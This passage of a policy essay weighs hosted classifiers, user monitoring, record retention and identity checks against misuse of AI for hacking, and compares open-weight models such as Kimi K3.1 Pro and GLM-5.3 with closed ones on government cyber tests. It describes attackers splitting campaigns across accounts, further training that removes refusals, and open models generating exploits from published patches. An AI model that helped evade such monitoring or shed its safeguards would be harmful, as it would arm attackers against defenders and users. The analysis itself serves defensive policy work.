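Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on established measures such as access control and user monitoring. Developers have largely done this. Anthropic and OpenAI get some of the missing information about who is asking through their access programmes, and monitoring can connect steps that a filter checks separately.

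Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of an attacker's requests is only 1.3 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. After $n$ such requests, the odds that the account is malicious are about

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1.3^{\,n}$$

After one request, the chance is about 0.01%, far too low to justify a block. It rises to about 21% after 30 requests and about 78% after 40. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that each request adds independent evidence, which isn't quite true of real requests. But the example shows how a campaign made up of unremarkable tasks can become conspicuous. The espionage group sent thousands of requests, several per second at its peak, so this kind of evidence would have built up quickly.

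A user's request history is less useful for telling an attacker from a professional tester, because testers do much the same things for weeks. If each request is equally likely to come from either, the 1.3 becomes 1 and the odds never change. An investigator then needs facts from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from the target's owner. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds suspicious activity through outside intelligence partners and public sources as well as its own detection tools.

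Attackers can also divide their work among several accounts, which leaves less evidence in each. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic said it was developing new techniques for investigating operations distributed this way.

### The cost to privacy

A developer has to keep requests to connect them over time, and somebody may eventually read them. Anthropic's investigators review what a suspicious user did and, where the evidence allows, try to identify the user. Most people whose records Anthropic keeps have done nothing wrong, and neither have many of those whose activity looks suspicious at first. For example, a security researcher who studies government spyware might produce a record much like an attacker's and have good reasons not to want it connected with her name.

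Stored records can also reach people other than the company's investigators. Anthropic publishes regular reports on government requests for user data, and the more a company stores, the more a government can ask for. Someone who stole the records might also find details of unrepaired security flaws.

Developers can reduce the loss of privacy by having software do the first check, so that people read only the accounts it flags. They can also limit how long they keep records. Anthropic, for example, normally keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. A shorter limit protects honest users better, but it makes slow attackers harder to detect, because their work may stretch over a longer period than the records cover.

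Keeping records for a limited time seems justified for models that can carry out much of an attack themselves, because every later stage of an investigation depends on those records. Without them, Anthropic could still have banned an account that looked suspicious in September 2025, but it would have had trouble finding the other accounts or working out which organisations to warn.

The case for checking every user's identity is weaker. A check can deter people who fear prosecution and make it harder to open a new account after a ban. But it does little to stop a spy with false papers or a criminal using someone else's API key, and it requires everyone else to give up their anonymity. Anthropic and OpenAI currently ask for identity documents mainly from people who want lighter cyber safeguards. Mistaken approvals could do the most harm in these cases, and the applicants get something in return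 for identifying themselves.

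## How much do filters achieve once similar models can be downloaded?

Classifiers, stored records and identity checks work only on requests that pass through the developer's computers, so they do nothing against an attacker who runs a downloaded model. How much the filters on Fable and Astra achieve therefore depends on how good downloadable models are at hacking and how quickly they catch up.

### Why a hosted filter doesn't come with the weights

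A hosted model's classifiers run on the developer's servers and are not part of the model's weights. Whoever runs the program that generates text from the weights chooses whether to run classifiers with it.

A model's refusals come with its weights, but further training can remove them, much as it can restore unlearned knowledge. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a developer that publishes the weights also can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model.

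The size of a downloadable model is a modest obstacle to attackers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a desktop computer has. But an attacker can rent suitable machines or pay a company that hosts the model. The company could run its own classifiers, though the attacker could look for one that doesn't.

Some open-weight models have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

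### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together just before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or attacks. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards of the American comparison models so that they could measure those models' capabilities.

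One test was ExploitBench, which covers 41 browser flaws and was also used by OpenAI for Astra. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which the institutes think would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
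| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks finished | 1 in 10 | up to 7 in 10 |

K3's 32% on ExploitBench came from credit for intermediate stages, so it isn't the share of flaws that K3 exploited. K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. Its single success on the simulated network shows that it could sometimes attack a small, badly defended company without help, once it had a way in. The simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately included.

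Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra, ran its own copy of K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of these challenges, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. K3 solved none of the challenges in a harder set based on real targets. Irregular thought K3 was held back more by unreliability over long tasks than by gaps in its security knowledge.

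The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that hosted filters may have helped hold K3 back. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If it did, those answers would have contained little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for it. The filters would then keep that information from rival developers as well as attackers. This explanation is plausible, but K3 was also behind in mathematics, which Anthropic doesn't filter, and Moonshot's next model caught up with Anthropic's June model within months.

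### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026

That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had tried to remove some of its hacking skill by leaving security data out of its later training. UK AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, or ranges, with stronger security than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it to customers. Both used the same tools and had no internet access.

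Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each range.

| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | starts inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine | finished 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 of 23 | finished 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | starts outside with no passwords, and has to get in through one vulnerable website | finished 1 of 10 | finished none, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
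| Zero Energy | no planted route and no known weakness | finished none of 12 | finished none of 12 |

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI needed no jailbreak, as AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also notes. A successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten would spend about $140 per success, which would deter few attackers.

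"Comparable" is a loose term with so few attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%. The average numbers of steps were close, and they are more informative than the success rates. AISI didn't test exploit development, where K3 had been weakest. The test networks also had no active defenders or cloud services, so the results apply to small companies with basic protection and no one monitoring their networks.

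Neither model could break into Zero Energy, the range without a known weakness, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every run they completed. The best hosted models were therefore still well ahead in December, even though K3.1 Pro had matched a hosted model from June.

This comparison was run with Mythos 5's safeguards off, so it measures capability, which is the right basis for estimating a lag. It doesn't show what each developer offers the public. In June, the public could use Mythos 5 only as Fable 5, behind its classifiers. K3.1 Pro now gives anyone who asks help comparable to that of Mythos 5 without safeguards.

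### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their dates. In July, AISI did this with 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and with its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 from June performed like the best closed models of February, four months earlier. On the networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the evidence for the longer figure weaker because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

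Epoch AI, a research group, compared models on an index that combines several cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. The best open-weight model in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models scored 171. Some scores in the index are based on only a few tests.

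The two estimates are closer than they seem. AISI counted up to the open model's release, while Epoch AI counted up to the date of its analysis in October. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had already appeared in August. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3's lag would be about four or five months. Epoch AI's figure grows each month until somebody publishes a better open model, then drops.

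K3.1 Pro fits the same range. Moonshot launched it about four and a half months after Mythos 5 and published the weights in November, nearly five months after Mythos 5. The lag in general ability may be a little shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, but it used different tests, so we can't attribute the difference to filters.

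If the lag holds, an open-weight model should match Astra, released in early September, between January and April 2027. AISI also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. Catching up could take longer if developers stop publishing their strongest weights. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), retelling a Reuters story, reports that in October China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and on tools that find flaws automatically. The account doesn't make clear whether the controls would apply to published weights.

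### A filter as a delay

A hosted filter can therefore delay attackers' access to a given level of hacking skill, but only until someone publishes an equally skilled model. When Fable 5 launched in June, it would have offered everybody Mythos 5's full ability if it hadn't had classifiers. The classifiers made attackers who couldn't find a jailbreak wait until the autumn for similar ability.

Filters provide less protection as downloadable models improve. In July, the leading US models could build complete exploits for about half of the flaws in ExploitBench, while the downloadable K3 could not build any, so the filters were blocking a great deal of help that K3 could not provide. Blocking the same help now achieves much less, though the filter on Astra still blocks access to skills that no downloadable model has shown.

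AISI regards the lag before similar models can be downloaded as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use that time only if they have the stronger model, or its findings, while attackers don't, so access programmes matter as much as the filter. Organisations that got Mythos Preview in April had about seven months before K3.1 Pro's weights became public.

Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast patches spread. Suppose a patch is ready on the day the closed model appears, and defenders install it on half of the remaining vulnerable systems every $h$ months. After a lag of $L$ months, the share still vulnerable is

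$$2^{-L/h}$$

| Time to patch half the remaining systems (invented) | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |

A browser that updates itself would do better than the systems in the first row. Hospital software might belong in the last row, because someone has to test each update before installing it on machines that patients depend on. Halving the patching time would then leave 40% of systems vulnerable, whereas extending the lag from four months to seven would leave 45%. Real defenders also have to find the flaw and write the patch first, which uses up part of the lag.

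### Do defenders use the time?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to get through 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days and found a 20-year-old bug, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Some of the flaws would have helped an attacker escape the part of the browser that confines web pages. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that fuzzing, the usual way to find bugs by feeding a program random input, rarely finds flaws of this kind.

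Firefox is close to a best case for defenders, with a skilled security team and automatic updates. Its users are still exposed for a while after each fix, because Mozilla publishes the fix in the source code before the update reaches them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six Firefox releases. The model produced a working exploit for every release, at roughly $1,000 each.

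This weakens the case for delay. As defenders repair more flaws, they publish more fixes, and an attacker with an open model can study those fixes even if he couldn't find the flaws himself. He doesn't have to wait for an open model as good as Mythos. Defenders still gain from finding flaws early, but much less if updates reach users weeks after the fixes are published.

Other software doesn't have an organization like Mozilla to maintain it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical disclosures in late October that people called "Black October". Incident responders were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working, but he expected the rise in newly reported flaws to take a long time to level off. The developer jyn similarly argues in *a year to fix security* that AI can find and repair flaws quickly, and that the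 hard part is deploying the fixes. The volunteer with the open-source library might repair her code within a day and then wait a year for some of its users to install the new version.

### Would attackers have used the hosted model?

A delay achieves little if attackers would never have used the filtered model. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where specialists watch for misuse, when open models are only months behind and can be adapted for attacks. He proposes making advanced cyber skills widely available in hosted models, with monitoring and a fast response to abuse. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more computing power.

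Attackers do use open tools. Axios reported in August that open-source AI agents had been used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But the spies and criminals in Anthropic's threat reports used Claude, even though the company could monitor them. Those reports can't show how many others avoided Claude, but they show that some capable attackers will use a monitored model if their requests aren't blocked.

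In June, Uren (2026) went further than Saxe, arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made restrictions on Mythos pointless. The joint test of K3 a month later doesn't support this, since K3 built no complete exploits. His argument is now stronger for skills at the level of June's closed models, but it doesn't yet apply to Astra's skills.

Theft could end the delay much sooner. Someone who copied Astra's weights from OpenAI's computers could run the model without its classifiers the same day and train away its refusals. A spy agency would probably keep the copy to itself, so the filter would still delay everyone else, but a thief who published the weights would end the delay for all attackers. The filter therefore depends on strict security around the weights. That security matters most just after a release, when the stolen model would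 be furthest ahead of the open ones.

### Moonshot's case for gradual release

According to Maier, Moonshot accepts that timing matters and argues that advanced skills should spread gradually, but it favors open access because this helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Open weights also let these teams keep their code on their own machines and use the model without applying for access. For example, a hospital that can't send its software to an American company could check it with K3.1 Pro.

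At the launch, Maier noted that outsiders couldn't check Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for three months, because the claim relied on an in-house test. AISI has since partly checked it, and K3.1 Pro looks level with a June model rather than behind it. Moonshot's test measured exploit development, though, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

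Using public closed models as the yardstick has a larger problem. Fable 5 had been public for months when K3.1 Pro came out, but classifiers had kept its hacking skills from the public. If Moonshot counts a filtered model as public, it can stay behind the frontier and still give unvetted users skills they could not easily get before.

Z.ai chose a shorter delay for GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Software makers can fix some flaws in that time, but most slow-moving organisations need longer to install the fixes.

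AISI agrees that open weights have benefits, including for its own safety research, but warns that publishing a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in June, but Moonshot has no control over the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

An assessment at release also can't show how capable a model will become with further training. The two institutes found in July that K3 was well behind the leading models. Three months later, Moonshot had trained the same base model further to produce K3.1 Pro. That took a great deal of computing power and expertise, but K3's weights are public, so any other group with enough of both could try the same and leave the security data in.
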